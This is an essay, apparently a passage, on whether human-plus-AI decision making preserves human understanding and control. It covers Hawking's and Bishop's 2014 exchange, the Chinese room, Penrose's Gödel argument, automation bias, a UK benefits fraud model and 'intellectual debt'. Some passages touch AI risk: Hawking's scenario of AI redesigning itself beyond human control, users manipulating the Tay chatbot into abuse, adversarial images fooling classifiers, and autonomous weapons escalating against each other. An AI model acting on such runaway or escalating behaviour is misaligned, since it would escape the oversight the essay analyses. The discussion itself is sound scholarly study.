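# Does "human plus AI" preserve human understanding? The debate over human oversight of automated decisions

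## The 2014 dispute and the three questions it raises

Human oversight of automated decisions means that a person monitors a decision-making computer system, evaluates its output, and can step in when it goes wrong. This definition comes from *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which watches over privacy in the European Union's own institutions. Public bodies and companies use such systems to assess benefit claims, screen job applicants, approve credit and help diagnose disease. Some systems use machine learning, in which software derives its rules from past cases, while others apply rules that a programmer wrote.

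People often defend human oversight of automated decisions on the grounds that a human plus an AI must be better than an AI alone. Engineers and psychologists had debated for decades whether this is true, and whether the human still understands what is going on, when a short public exchange in Britain in December 2014 made the two sides unusually clear.

### Hawking's interview and the replies

On 2 December 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking demonstrated in London a new communication system that the chip maker Intel had built for him. Motor neurone disease had left him almost entirely paralysed, and he chose letters on a screen with a sensor that detected movements of his cheek. The new software learned from his writing and predicted his next characters and words. According to Intel (2014), he now had to type less than 20 percent of the characters himself.

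The BBC aired an interview with him the same day. Imperial College London's *Professor Murray Shanahan replies to Stephen Hawking* reports that his warning came in response to a question about this equipment, which used a basic form of AI. He first said that the primitive AI that already existed had proved very useful. He then said, as AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014) reported, that "the development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race." He seems to have used "full" to mean AI that could match or surpass people. He argued that once humans had built such a machine, it would go on to redesign itself at an increasing rate. Humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete, and the machine would supersede them.

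Mark Bishop, professor of cognitive computing at Goldsmiths, University of London, disagreed with Hawking's picture of people and machines as rivals and put them on the same side. The following week, in The Independent's *Stephen Hawking right about dangers of AI... but for the wrong reasons*, he argued that computers lack understanding and consciousness, and that this "humanity gap" means a human working with any AI will always be more powerful than that AI alone. A commentator in HuffPost UK's *Artifical Intelligence* (the headline's spelling) accepted that this might be true but called it a possible Pyrrhic victory, one in which the winner loses too much, because algorithms remove the need to understand why things happen. The commentator also doubted that the people who thought they controlled the algorithms really did.

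From this point, the disagreement is about ordinary arrangements in which a person and a program share a decision, rather than Hawking's scenario. Discussing it requires a few terms.

### In the loop, on the loop, and other terms

Bishop later argued in a chapter, *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, that AI "with humans in the loop" may yet be a force for good. People use the phrase loosely. Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute, in *Humans in the loop*, apply it to any process or design that builds human oversight, intervention and collaboration into automated decision-making. In a stricter and more useful sense, a human is in the loop when a person must approve or make each decision before it takes effect. With predictive text, for example, the phone suggests a word but adds it to the message only when the writer taps it.

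A human *on* the loop watches a system that acts by itself, and can intervene. For example, supermarket self-checkouts take payment without the attendant, who walks over when a light flashes. Both phrases are common in writing about weapons, and *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) uses them in much the same senses when discussing the US Department of Defense. But in its 2012 report on armed robots, Human Rights Watch classed some weapons with a human on the loop as fully autonomous because the supervision was so limited. An attendant watching sixty tills would provide similarly limited supervision.

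Those terms describe who does what. Researchers use two more to describe how well it goes. *Augmentation* means that the person with AI does better than the person alone, as when a driver new to a city finds her way more quickly with a navigation app than without it. *Synergy* means that the person with AI does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. A writer with a spell-checker can achieve it, because the program catches typos she would have missed and she catches correctly spelled words in the wrong place, so the page has fewer errors than either would have left. The driver may not achieve synergy. If she keeps second-guessing the app and would have arrived sooner by following it, she has done better than she would have alone but worse than the app's directions would have allowed.

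*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) observes that people who talk about the potential of human-AI systems mostly have synergy in mind, often without saying so. Otherwise they would use the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.

Bishop's claim matches neither term exactly, since he compared the pair with the AI alone. Suppose a person gets 90 cases in 100 right, an AI gets 70, and the two together get 80. The pair beats the AI, as Bishop said it would, but the person would have done better alone. If the person instead gets 70 and the AI 90, the pair's 80 counts as augmentation, but Bishop's claim fails. Neither case is synergy, which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, test for by comparing the pair with whichever of the two did better alone in the same experiment. A report that "people did better with AI" therefore doesn't show whether the pair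 did better than the AI alone.

*Opacity* means that a system's users cannot follow its steps from input to output. A bank clerk is working with an opaque system if she can see an applicant's salary, address and credit score but cannot tell how the salary and address produced the score. It makes little difference to her whether the calculation is too complicated for her to follow or the bank keeps it secret.

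*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to miss what the system misses, despite evidence to the contrary. For example, a driver may follow her navigation app down a road despite a sign saying it is closed, and a writer may miss that she typed "form" instead of "from" because the spell-checker did not underline it. EDPS describes how the bias can arise without a conscious decision to defer, because the system's output frames the choices before the person weighs them and nudges her towards one.

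### The benefits officer

Suppose a government department that pays benefits uses an algorithm to score each claim for its risk of fraud and flag those with the highest scores. The flagged claims go to an officer, the human in the loop, who sees the flag and the claimant's file and decides whether to pay.

Britain has a working system close to this one. People who claim Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance before their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances in 2024/25, worth £0.8 billion. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public DWP record from December 2025, describes a machine-learning model that estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent. According to the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, the model has been in use since around 2022 and flags claims whose score passes a threshold. An employee then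 reviews the available information and approves or declines the request. DWP states that there is always a human decision, but this can only refer to requests that reach an employee, since according to the same record others are approved automatically.

Unlike the imagined officer, the real employees do not see the risk score, and nobody tells them that the model sent the case. The department also mixes in requests from a control group, so a referral does not prove that the score was high. It presents these measures as protection against human bias, and they should help, because it is hard to defer to a model without knowing whether it flagged the case. But they also prevent employees from understanding why the model picked a particular claimant. Claimants cannot find out from the public record either, because the department has withheld the model's architecture and the data behind it.

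"Human plus AI" makes the officer's position sound like one thing that is either satisfactory or not. There are really three questions to ask about it:

- Does the pair decide better than the algorithm alone?
- Does the officer understand why the algorithm flagged a claim?
- Can the officer stop a wrong decision?

Bishop's claim is an answer to the question about better decisions. Settling it requires comparing the officer's final decisions with what would have happened if the flags had taken effect automatically. Other comparisons are easily mistaken for this one. DWP, for example, reports that its model is around three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as a random sample of requests. That is a good reason to prefer the model to picking files at random, but it doesn't show whether the employees improve on the model, because the department uses the employees' own decisions to measure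 both groups of requests.

The commentator's worry about understanding concerns what the officer knows. To understand why a flag was raised, in the sense that matters here, the officer must grasp the reasons well enough to explain the flag to the claimant and say what would have changed it. Knowing that the score was high is not enough, and neither is knowing in general how fraud models work.

To stop a wrong decision, a person must notice that it is wrong and have the power to *override* it, which means replacing the system's answer with another. Drawing on work by Sterz and colleagues, EDPS lists several separate conditions for effective oversight, including the technical means to intervene, the information needed to understand the system's decisions, and the operator's freedom to act on her own judgement. An officer may have an override button but not be free to use it, because she knows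 her manager will reprimand her.

The three questions often have the same answer, since an officer who knows the reason for a flag has a better chance of seeing that it is mistaken. But depending on how the office is run, the answer for the same officer can be yes to any one of the questions and no to the other two.

Suppose first that the office lets her correct the file and nothing else. She phones each flagged claimant, finds that some records are out of date, and enters the right address or rent. The algorithm scores the request again, and office rules require her to sign whatever decision follows from the new score. Her corrections make the decisions more accurate than the algorithm's would be alone. Yet she doesn't know what determined any of the scores, and when a corrected file still produces a flag that she believes is wrong, she has to sign the refusal anyway.

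In another office the screen shows her the full reasons for each flag. The algorithm flagged one man because his bank account appears on three other claims, and with a different account his request would have gone through. She recognises the account as that of a hostel that manages money for its residents, and all four claims are honest. She fully understands the flag and can explain it to him in a sentence. But here too she must sign in line with the score, and this time the file contains no error for her to correct. Every decision, right or wrong, is the one the algorithm would have made alone.

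A third office lets her override any decision but doesn't give her the algorithm's reasons. She listens to claimants on the telephone and releases the payments of those she believes. Suppose the algorithm flags 100 requests, of which 80 are fraudulent and 20 are honest. She releases 30, of which 10 are honest and 20 are from convincing fraudsters. She has stopped 10 wrong refusals, more than in the hostel case, where she understood everything. But the office is right about only 70 requests, while the algorithm alone would have refused all 100 and been right about 80.

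Whether the office has done worse depends on how it weighs its mistakes. A simple tally counts refusing an honest claimant and paying a fraudulent one as equal errors. Her overrides prevented ten wrongful refusals but allowed twenty fraudulent payments, so the office is better off with her if one wrongful refusal does more than twice the harm of one fraudulent payment.

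## Bishop's claim that a human with an AI will always beat the AI alone

When Bishop answered Hawking, he was an AI researcher who had come to doubt part of his own field. In the podcast interview Pondering AI's *Plain Talk About Talking AI with J Mark Bishop*, he says he advocated AI and building machines that act like humans when he began the doctorate he completed in 1989. An argument by the philosopher John Searle changed his mind. He was already a well-known critic of what AI could achieve when he later chaired the UK's society for AI.

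He made his case against Hawking in three places. His New Scientist essay of 2014, *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, explains why he thinks computers cannot replicate the human mind, but it doesn't mention humans and AIs working together. That claim comes from his interview with The Independent and his 2015 chapter on the singularity. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

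1. Computers have no genuine understanding.
2. Computers have no consciousness.
3. Computers have no mathematical insight.
4. So there will always be a humanity gap, meaning human capacities that no computation can have.
5. Because of this gap, a human working with any AI will always be more powerful than that AI alone.
6. So AI will not run away from us by building better and better AI until it exceeds human performance in every domain.

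Bishop accepts that computers will keep getting better at particular tasks such as playing chess, driving and predicting the weather. But he rejects "strong AI", Searle's name for the view that a computer with the right program would really have a mind. His first three premises therefore cover every possible program, however large, on any computer, however fast. The weaknesses of today's computers could not show that a human with an AI will always beat the AI alone.

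### Understanding and the Chinese room

Searle devised his argument in the late 1970s, when he was due to visit an AI laboratory at Yale. Researchers there claimed that their programs understood simple stories. If someone gave a program the story of Jack and Jill and asked why Jack went up the hill, it could reply that he went to fetch a pail of water. Searle was astonished that anyone would call this understanding.

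Searle imagines himself locked in a room with piles of paper covered in Chinese characters, which he cannot read or even recognise as Chinese. A rulebook in English tells him how to match the characters by shape and which ones to hand out in response to those that come in. Unknown to him, the people outside are giving him stories and questions, and he is returning answers as good as a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He concludes that if following the rules doesn't give him any understanding of the language, it doesn't give the computer any either.

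Bishop (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It*, explains the Chinese room argument. Programs manipulate symbols only by their shape (syntax), while minds have thoughts that are about something (semantics). The room is meant to show that syntax is not sufficient for semantics, and therefore that no program is a mind. A better program would not change this conclusion, because it would only give the man in the room a longer rulebook.

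The best-known objection is the "systems reply". Its supporters grant that the man doesn't understand Chinese, just as a single brain cell doesn't understand English, but say that the whole system of man, rulebook and papers does understand Chinese. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that these supporters cannot say where in the system the understanding is or how to measure it. It also argues that because Searle has not defined understanding, he can always respond that whatever the system has is not the real thing, and that he ultimately relies on the claim that understanding requires the causal powers of biological neurons.

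Bishop answers the systems reply with an example about a joke. Suppose someone tells Searle a joke in English and then passes the same joke into the room in Chinese. He can respond suitably to both, but he finds only the English one funny. He never gets the Chinese one because he lacks an essential part of understanding, the feeling of grasping the meaning.

The example doesn't defeat the systems reply, whose defenders already agree that the man understands no Chinese. They can say that the system gets the joke, in which case the man's failure to laugh doesn't show that the system lacks understanding. The example does show what Bishop means by understanding, though. If understanding has to include a feeling, then his first premise depends on his second, and he needs a separate argument that computers feel nothing.

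Philosophers have not settled the matter. Bishop co-edited a book on the Chinese room in 2002 and told Pondering AI that a significant number of its contributors, if not half, doubted that Searle's argument had succeeded. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the field as deeply divided over whether language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, understand what they read and write.

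### Would causal reasoning help?

In his 2021 paper, Bishop argues against a rival explanation of why AI makes foolish mistakes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl had called the achievements of deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, mere "curve fitting". In Pearl's view, these systems learn which things go together without learning what causes what. He describes a ladder with three rungs. On the lowest, a system finds associations, such as that customers who buy toothpaste often buy floss. On the second, it can predict the effect of an action, such as whether taking an aspirin will relieve a headache. On the third, it can reason about what would have happened otherwise, such as whether the headache would still have gone away without the aspirin.

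Pearl believes that a machine with a good causal model could reach the top rung, and that this is the route to human-level AI. The benefits officer also needs to reason at that rung, because she has to be able to say what would have changed a flag.

Bishop replies that AI's trouble with causes is only one case of a general failure to understand anything. Searle's argument applies to a causal model as much as to any other program. The man in the room could answer questions about aspirin correctly by following rules for working through a causal diagram, without knowing that the questions were about headaches.

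Bishop offers examples from the 2010s. Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016, and within a day users had taught it to post racist abuse. Tay could identify nouns and verbs but had no understanding of who Hitler was. In 2018 researchers altered the surface of a 3D-printed turtle so that an image classifier classified it as a rifle from every viewpoint they tested, though people could still see it was a turtle.

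These failures show that the systems of the time lacked something that people have, but not whether it was a causal model, as Pearl thinks, or a kind of understanding that no program could supply. Near the end of the paper, Bishop also concedes that "deep understanding" is not always necessary for building a device that does a particular job. This concession matters a good deal for his claim about human-AI pairs.

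### Consciousness and the dancing pixies

For his second premise, Bishop relies on his own "Dancing with Pixies" argument, a reductio ad absurdum. He accepts, for the sake of argument, his opponents' claim that a robot could have conscious experiences simply because its computer runs the right program, then derives an absurd conclusion from it.

Bishop starts with a simple machine that Alan Turing described, a wheel that clicks through three positions, A, B and C, and then starts again. A car's milometer can reproduce the wheel's behaviour as it counts up if we label the reading 0 "A", 1 "B", 2 "C", 3 "A" again, and so on.

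A robot's program is harder to copy because it responds to input. Turing's wheel can also have input, from a brake that holds it in place. Its next position then depends on the brake, and the number of possible sequences soon becomes enormous. But if we know when the brake was on during a given period, we only have to match one sequence, which we can do by labelling the milometer's readings. We can do the same for the robot by recording everything its sensors detect over ten minutes and listing the states its computer goes through. With the right labels, the milometer goes through the same states in the same order.

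A rock could replace the milometer. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that any ordinary object open to outside influences is never in exactly the same overall state twice, so its successive states can carry the labels. If going through those states gives the robot its experiences, the rock must have them too, and so must Bishop's teacup and chair. This is a form of panpsychism, the view that consciousness is everywhere. Bishop finds it implausible and concludes that running a program cannot produce consciousness.

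The philosopher David Chalmers objected that the rock reproduces only a single run of the program. If the robot's sensors had detected something else, its computer would have responded differently, but the rock would have behaved the same. On this view, running a program depends partly on counterfactuals, meaning what the system would have done with other inputs. A calculator and a slip of paper reading "7 × 8 = 56" both give the right answer to that sum, but only the calculator would have given the right answer to a different one.

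Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, responds by imagining two robots looking at a red square. The first runs a full program, and the second steps through a fixed list of the states the first goes through. Chalmers's objection implies that only the first could experience red. Bishop then turns the first robot into the second by deleting, one at a time, the branches of the program that it never uses while the square stays in view. If Chalmers is right, the experience would have to disappear at some point. But each deletion removes only code that the computer was not running, and Bishop thinks it implausible that such code could affect what the robot feels.

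Chalmers answered that the second robot no longer responds to its input and merely acts like a clockwork toy. So Bishop supposes that a fault in the first robot's camera link keeps a red square in its memory, whatever is in front of it. This robot has also stopped responding to the world, but its program and data are unchanged, so, he says, its experience must be unchanged too.

I am not sure that this reply reaches the objection.

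The program behind the faulty link still has all its branches, and would have behaved differently if its memory had held a different image. The argument then rests on the judgement that code that never runs cannot matter. This is plausible, but someone who thinks that running a program depends partly on what the machine would do in other circumstances has a reason to reject it.

Some philosophers would also resist the final step. Goff (2023), in *Science vs. Scientism in Consciousness Research*, stands by his case for panpsychism. But this gives little support to belief in conscious AI, because if a rock can have the robot's experiences, the program has contributed nothing special.

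### Mathematical insight and Gödel's theorem

The third premise comes from the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, who built on a theorem the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. Gödel showed that if such a system is consistent (it never contradicts itself) and can handle basic arithmetic, there is a true arithmetical statement it cannot prove.

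He did this by constructing a statement that amounts to "This statement cannot be proved in this system." If the system proved it, the system would have proved something false. A sound system proves only truths, so it cannot prove the statement, and the statement is therefore true.

In 1961 the philosopher J.R. Lucas used Gödel's theorem to make an argument about minds. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* explains, he held that a machine producing theorems of arithmetic corresponds to a formal system, so there must be a true statement that the machine cannot produce but a human can see is true. Adding that statement to the machine doesn't help, because the enlarged machine has a new statement it cannot prove.

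Penrose's version uses computations that never stop. A computer told to find an odd number that is the sum of even numbers will search for ever, and mathematicians can prove this. Suppose that a single program, A, contained every method mathematicians have for proving that a computation never stops. A halts only when it has established this, and it is never wrong. In Bishop's presentation, the argument then goes like this:

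1. Number all the computations that take one number as input, and write Cₚ(n) for computation number p working on the number n. If A(p, n) halts, then Cₚ(n) never stops.
2. Now use the same number twice. If A(n, n) halts, then Cₙ(n) never stops.
3. A(n, n) is itself a computation on one number, so it must appear somewhere on the list, say in place k. That means A(n, n) = Cₖ(n).
4. Let n be k. Then A(k, k) = Cₖ(k).
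5. By step 2, if A(k, k) halts, Cₖ(k) never stops. But they are the same computation, so if it halts, it never stops. This is a contradiction, so it cannot halt.

We have just worked out that Cₖ(k) never stops. A cannot show this, because A would have to stop to do so. Penrose concludes that A doesn't contain all our methods, and that no program could.

The weak point is the assumption that A is never wrong. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, points out that a formal system with our reasoning powers could also prove that *if* it is consistent, its Gödel statement is true. It could not prove that it is consistent, but we may not be able to prove that about ourselves either. The system might be as complicated as the brain, and there is no reason to think we could examine something that complicated and see that it was reliable. Penrose argues that we would recognise each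 of its axioms and rules as valid. Chalmers replies that a simulation of a brain, or a neural network, need not break down into axioms and rules that anyone could check.

Penrose has a second argument, which Chalmers considers much better. It doesn't require us to examine the system, but it assumes we know for certain that our own reasoning is sound. Chalmers shows that this assumption alone leads to a contradiction. Let G be the statement "I do not believe G." If I believed G, I would be wrong, so if my reasoning is sound, I don't believe G, and G is true. But if I am certain that my reasoning is sound, I can conclude that G is true, which means that I believe it and am wrong. Any reasoner with this certainty would reach the same contradiction, computer or not, so the contradiction is no evidence that humans aren't computers.

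Bishop doesn't answer these objections in detail. He quotes the logician John Burgess, who said that the argument may be fallacious but that logicians disagree about exactly where. He also cites Penrose's observation that none of the commentators in a 1995 symposium disputed his conclusion that mathematicians do not use a *knowably* sound procedure. Chalmers, one of those commentators, accepted that conclusion because it doesn't undermine the case for AI. Our minds could still run on a sound program whose soundness we cannot establish. Wrigley, in *Gödel and the nature of the mind*, likewise rejects the weakest of the three premises, that Gödel's theorems show the mind to be non-computational.

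It is also the one that success at mathematics might seem to refute. If an AI solved every problem in a test that professional mathematicians found hard, many people would take that as proof of mathematical insight.

Someone who believes in the humanity gap could still do so even if a program solved every problem in the test. Penrose argues that for each program there is something it cannot establish, and the test might not include it. Bishop also distinguishes between getting an answer and understanding it. When asked on Pondering AI about ChatGPT passing professional exams, he said that it didn't understand that it had passed a bar exam and was just manipulating signals.

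If, as this defence implies, even a perfect score by the machine doesn't count against the gap, the gap gives us no reason to expect a human to score higher, or to improve the machine's score by helping it. Bishop can keep his premise about insight, but he cannot use it to predict who will do better at mathematics.

### Does the pair always win?

Even if all three premises are true, and computers lack understanding, consciousness and mathematical insight, it doesn't follow that a person improves the result whenever she works with one. In a passage quoted by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lucas says his argument shows only that the mind is better than the machine in one respect, and therefore different, not that it is uniformly better. Bishop needs to show that this difference makes a human with an AI "always more powerful" than the AI alone, and he says very little about how it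 does.

For Bishop's claim to hold, the capacity that the AI lacks has to matter for the task. Unlike her spreadsheet, an accountant knows what money is, but this doesn't help her add up ten thousand figures. If she adds them by hand and replaces the spreadsheet's total whenever hers differs, she will make the accounts less accurate. Her understanding is useful for spotting likely errors in the entries, such as a village school spending £400,000 on pencils.

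Even a relevant capacity can do harm if the person uses it in the wrong cases. When the benefits officer released payments to claimants she believed, she was using an understanding of people that the algorithm lacked, yet her office made more mistakes than the algorithm would have made alone. She also needed to know when her judgement was better than the algorithm's, which is a separate skill from understanding people.

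The machine may also reach the same result without understanding. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a language model's words have no literal meaning, because the model lacks the intentions that meaning requires. Yet they accept that people can use those words to acquire true beliefs and even knowledge. Bishop told Pondering AI that he found it philosophically interesting how much human knowledge a machine could replicate without deep understanding. The more it can replicate, the fewer tasks there are on which his gap gives the human an advantage.

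A more charitable reading of "more powerful" is that the pair can do a wider range of things than the AI alone. A chess program and its owner can, between them, play superb chess and comfort a crying child. If there are things only humans can do, the pair's range will always be wider than the machine's, provided the owner leaves the chess to the program. Some of what Bishop writes fits this reading, including his remark that future AI will fail to match "broader aspects of human mentality".

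On this reading, the claim follows almost automatically from the gap. But a benefits office, a hospital or a bank can no longer use it to decide whether to put a person in the loop for a particular kind of decision. To decide that, they would have to measure how the person and the AI together perform on those decisions.

### Runaway self-improvement

Bishop told The Independent that the runaway explosion Hawking feared won't happen because a human working with an AI will always beat the AI alone. He describes the end point of that explosion as AI that outperforms humans in every domain. AI will never reach that point if there is even one domain in which machines can never match humans.

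But Hawking's scenario only requires AI to be good enough at designing better AI, not to win at every task. The pair's lead over the AI alone wouldn't do much to prevent it. Suppose we could score research ability, and an AI scores 100 while a human working with it scores 110. A few years later, the AI scores 1,000 and the pair 1,010. The pair is ahead both times, but the AI's score has grown tenfold. Humans could even speed up this improvement by contributing to each new version.

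The gap would stop the runaway only if it limited AI research itself, so that progress stalled without a human contribution that no program could replace. In a footnote to his 2021 paper, Bishop quotes the Google engineer François Chollet, who argued in 2017 that if AI were going to improve itself in this way, it would already be doing so. For example, programs that design machine-learning systems would be producing better and better programs of the same kind.

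That argument relied on the state of the field in 2017, so it cannot show that later systems will stall as well. Even if people still contribute something to every advance in AI, they may not always do so. At any given moment, a shortfall inherent in computation would look just like one that the next model will remove.

### Artificial stupidity

Bishop worries about what people will let unintelligent machines do, a danger he calls "artificial stupidity". He worries most about weapons that can attack without a human decision. He is much less worried that robots will try to subjugate humanity, because he believes that a computer cannot form goals of its own and sees no reason why a robot would try this unless an engineer had programmed it to.

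Bishop was a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts concerned with such weapons. He doubted that the weapons could meet three obligations under the laws of war: distinguishing combatants from civilians, responding in proportion to a complex situation, and judging whether force was necessary at all. He borrowed an example from the 2012 Human Rights Watch report, in which a frightened mother runs after her two children near a soldier, shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns. A human soldier could recognise her fear and the children's game and hold fire, but a machine might detect only a person running towards it and two armed individuals.

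He also feared that autonomous systems would escalate a situation by reacting to one another. In April 2011 two competing pricing programs on Amazon drove the price of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book, up to $23,698,655.93. This required no understanding or malice in either program. South Korea had begun deploying armed robots experimentally along its border with the North in 2010. Bishop imagines that if the North did the same, the same process could turn a minor incursion into a war between two robot armies, possibly a nuclear war.

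This argument for keeping humans in the loop is much better than the argument that a human with an AI always beats the AI alone. It depends on Bishop's complaint that "current AI is still very lacking", not on whether a computer could ever understand, so someone has to check the complaint again as the technology improves. The argument also doesn't require the human to improve the average decision, because one person preventing one massacre could justify a great deal of unnecessary checking.

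It also makes his reassurance about runaway AI harder to accept. If two programs with no understanding can between them drive a price up to $23 million, a lack of understanding doesn't guarantee that other processes among machines will stay within bounds.

The human still has to be able to catch the mistake. Anyone who had looked at the price of the fly book would have known that something was wrong, but a few blurred figures on a screen are much harder to judge. The Korean robots had human operators in a nearby command centre. A spokesman for the manufacturer defended the robots by saying that soldiers on guard can fall asleep or lose concentration, but so can an operator watching a screen.

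## The objection that algorithms remove the need to understand

The commentator who replied to Bishop in December 2014 argued that people could lose control over what happens to them even if a human with an AI always beat the AI alone.

A HuffPost UK commentator argued that AI had already arrived as millions of separate algorithms, soon to be billions, each making a small decision for society. The commentator thought everyone had been watching for the wrong thing because people who enjoy building machines expect AI to arrive as a machine. The commentator compared the algorithms to genes and called the idea "the selfish algorithm". Genes have no intelligence or plans, but those that build bodies good at passing them on become common, even when this does the body no good. Algorithms that learn and adapt might shape society in a similar way, and the ones that spread would be those whose effects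 kept them in use.

The comparison with genes is weak. A fraud model stays in use because a manager keeps paying for it, and the manager can stop. Many algorithms, such as the one that adds up a shopping bill, never learn anything. But the commentator also makes a simpler claim that doesn't depend on the comparison, that algorithms "replace the human requirement to understand why things are happening" in order to control them. The key question is then who, or what, controls whom. The commentator's only remedy is to make the code transparent.

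A benefits department, for example, once needed investigators who knew how fraudsters worked in order to reduce fraud. If a model picks out fraudulent claims just as well, the department can let the investigators retire without replacing them, and its figures will look as good as before. Some years later, fraud is still low, but nobody in the department can explain why the model picks the claims it does or would know what to do if it stopped working.

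People can keep understanding a task after an algorithm removes the need to, just as some people still walk to work although cars made it unnecessary. The objection therefore needs a further premise, that people stop understanding what they no longer have to understand. This is plausible where understanding costs money, since employers rarely pay for what they don't need, but only experiments on learning and skill can establish how far it happens.

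The commentator also says that the loss may fall on humanity rather than on the individuals who use the algorithms. A manager who lets her last investigator go loses little, because she can call another department when something odd turns up. But if every department lets its investigators go, none of them will have anyone who can look into the problem.

### Knowing why and understanding why

Suppose that 95 of every 100 claims a fraud model flags are fraudulent. An officer who sees a flag then knows, or nearly knows, that the claim is fraudulent, but she has no idea why.

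Now suppose a colleague tells her that the model flagged the claimant because his bank account appears on three other claims. She can repeat this to him, so in one sense she knows why he was flagged. But when he asks whether it would have mattered if the other three claims had been his wife's, she can't answer, because nobody has told her what shared accounts have to do with fraud.

In *Understanding Why* (2016), the philosopher Alison Hills describes the understanding this officer lacks as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why something is true can follow an explanation of it, explain it in her own words, and work out what would have happened if the reasons had been different. Hills calls this "cognitive control". An officer who had it could tell the claimant that a shared account is suspicious because organised fraudsters collect several payments in one place, but that it is normal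 for a married couple to share one.

Some philosophers think that this is only more knowledge. The officer was short of facts, they would say, and would have understood if her colleague had also told her about fraudsters and married couples. Morita (2024), in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, describes the question as one of the most debated in the philosophy of understanding and sides with Hills against this view. Morita argues that we should judge whether someone knows a thing by how she came to believe it, and whether she understands it by what she has achieved. Lawler's *Understanding Why, Knowing Why, and Cognitive Achievements* explains that Duncan Pritchard draws a similar distinction. He holds that understanding why is, in a strong sense, an achievement of the person's own mind, while knowing why need not be, as when the officer's colleague did all the work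 for her.

A benefits office doesn't have to settle this dispute. Both sides can agree that the officer who gets a one-sentence explanation of the flag doesn't yet understand it, and an officer who sees only the flag has even less information.

Claimants have a stake too, because someone the state refuses money may ask why the refusal is fair. According to *The Object of Moral Understanding* (Dishaw, 2024), most recent work treats moral understanding as a kind of understanding why. If that is right, an officer might know from a reliable authority that a rule is fair and still be unable to defend it to someone who disagrees.

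### What happens when circumstances change

Two offices could make the same decisions for a year, all of them correct, even if the staff in one understood every flag and the staff in the other signed whatever the algorithm produced. An inspector who read the decisions could not tell the offices apart, so a record of correct joint decisions doesn't show that anyone understood them.

The difference may appear when circumstances change. Suppose the algorithm has learned to treat several new claims from one address as a sign of fraud. A river floods, and the council moves sixty families into a hotel. They all request an advance, giving the hotel as their address, and the algorithm flags every claim. Staff who understand the flag know that it works because honest strangers rarely claim from the same address. They also know that sixty honest families are now doing so, and they can set the flag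 aside before refusing anyone. The other office can judge the flags only by the algorithm's record, which was perfect until the flood.

Smith (2014), in *Explanation, understanding, and control*, makes this connection part of the definition of understanding. To understand why something is so, a person must have a successful explanation in mind and be able to use it to form rational intentions across a range of conceivable conditions, which include the flooded street.

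Control does not always require understanding. The second office could visit a few flagged claimants every week, notice that most of them were now honest, and switch the algorithm off. It would have kept control by checking results, without understanding the algorithm. But some families would have gone without money in the meantime, and the method works only where people can discover mistakes quickly and correct them. Understanding can help people foresee mistakes before they happen.

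### Intellectual debt and illusions of understanding

In *Intellectual Debt*, the law scholar Jonathan Zittrain (2019) wrote that machine learning at its best gives answers as short and impenetrable as those of a Magic 8-Ball, a fortune-telling toy, except that they seem to be consistently right. His name for the commentator's worry is "intellectual debt", which people take on when they accept such answers without looking for the theory behind them.

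Medicine has long run up debts of this kind. Zittrain points out in a 2022 chapter of the same title that chemists discovered aspirin in the late nineteenth century, but scientists could not explain how it worked until the late twentieth. The leaflet for the wakefulness drug modafinil still stated that its mechanism was unknown. He doesn't think anyone should refuse a life-saving drug for this reason. Taking on such a debt can be worthwhile, and the eventual explanation of aspirin gave researchers ideas for better painkillers.

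He has three worries about the debt. First, people who don't know how a system works can't easily predict what it will do in unusual cases. For example, students at MIT altered a photograph of a cat in a way that no person would notice, and Google's image classifier labelled it guacamole.

Second, systems interact. If nobody knows how any of the drugs on the market work, the only way to find out which combinations are dangerous is to try them. Ten drugs make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, not counting combinations of three or more. Zittrain expects the same difficulty wherever the output of one model becomes the input of another.

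His third worry is about science. Companies hold much of the data and may be satisfied with answers that work, and if public funding follows them, academics will have less reason to look for explanations. This is the commentator's point about need again. The debt does no lasting harm if someone later finds the explanations, but the researchers who could find them may see no demand for that work.

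Zittrain suggests that society keep a kind of balance sheet that records where it relies on answers without theories, so that researchers know where to look. This assumes that people know what they don't understand, which the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett doubt. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), they argue that scientists who use AI tools may come to believe that they understand more than they do, and may mistake the questions that the tools can handle for all the questions there are.

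Protein structure prediction shows how the first of these illusions might arise. A protein is a chain that folds into a shape, and its shape affects what it does. King (2026) observes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that deep learning systems often predict accurately without the explicit theories that scientists have traditionally favoured. AlphaFold, the best-known of these systems, has supplied predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. A biologist can look up the final shape of almost any protein without learning how it folds, but she might easily feel that she understands the folding too.

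If Messeri and Crockett are right, no one will notice part of the debt. But they identify a risk without measuring how often scientists succumb to it. Their argument also applies to some kinds of AI more than others. King's own robot scientist, Adam, which ran experiments on yeast genes in the 2000s, represented its competing hypotheses in logic, so a biologist could read them and see what each experiment was for.

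### The 722 mathematical manuscripts

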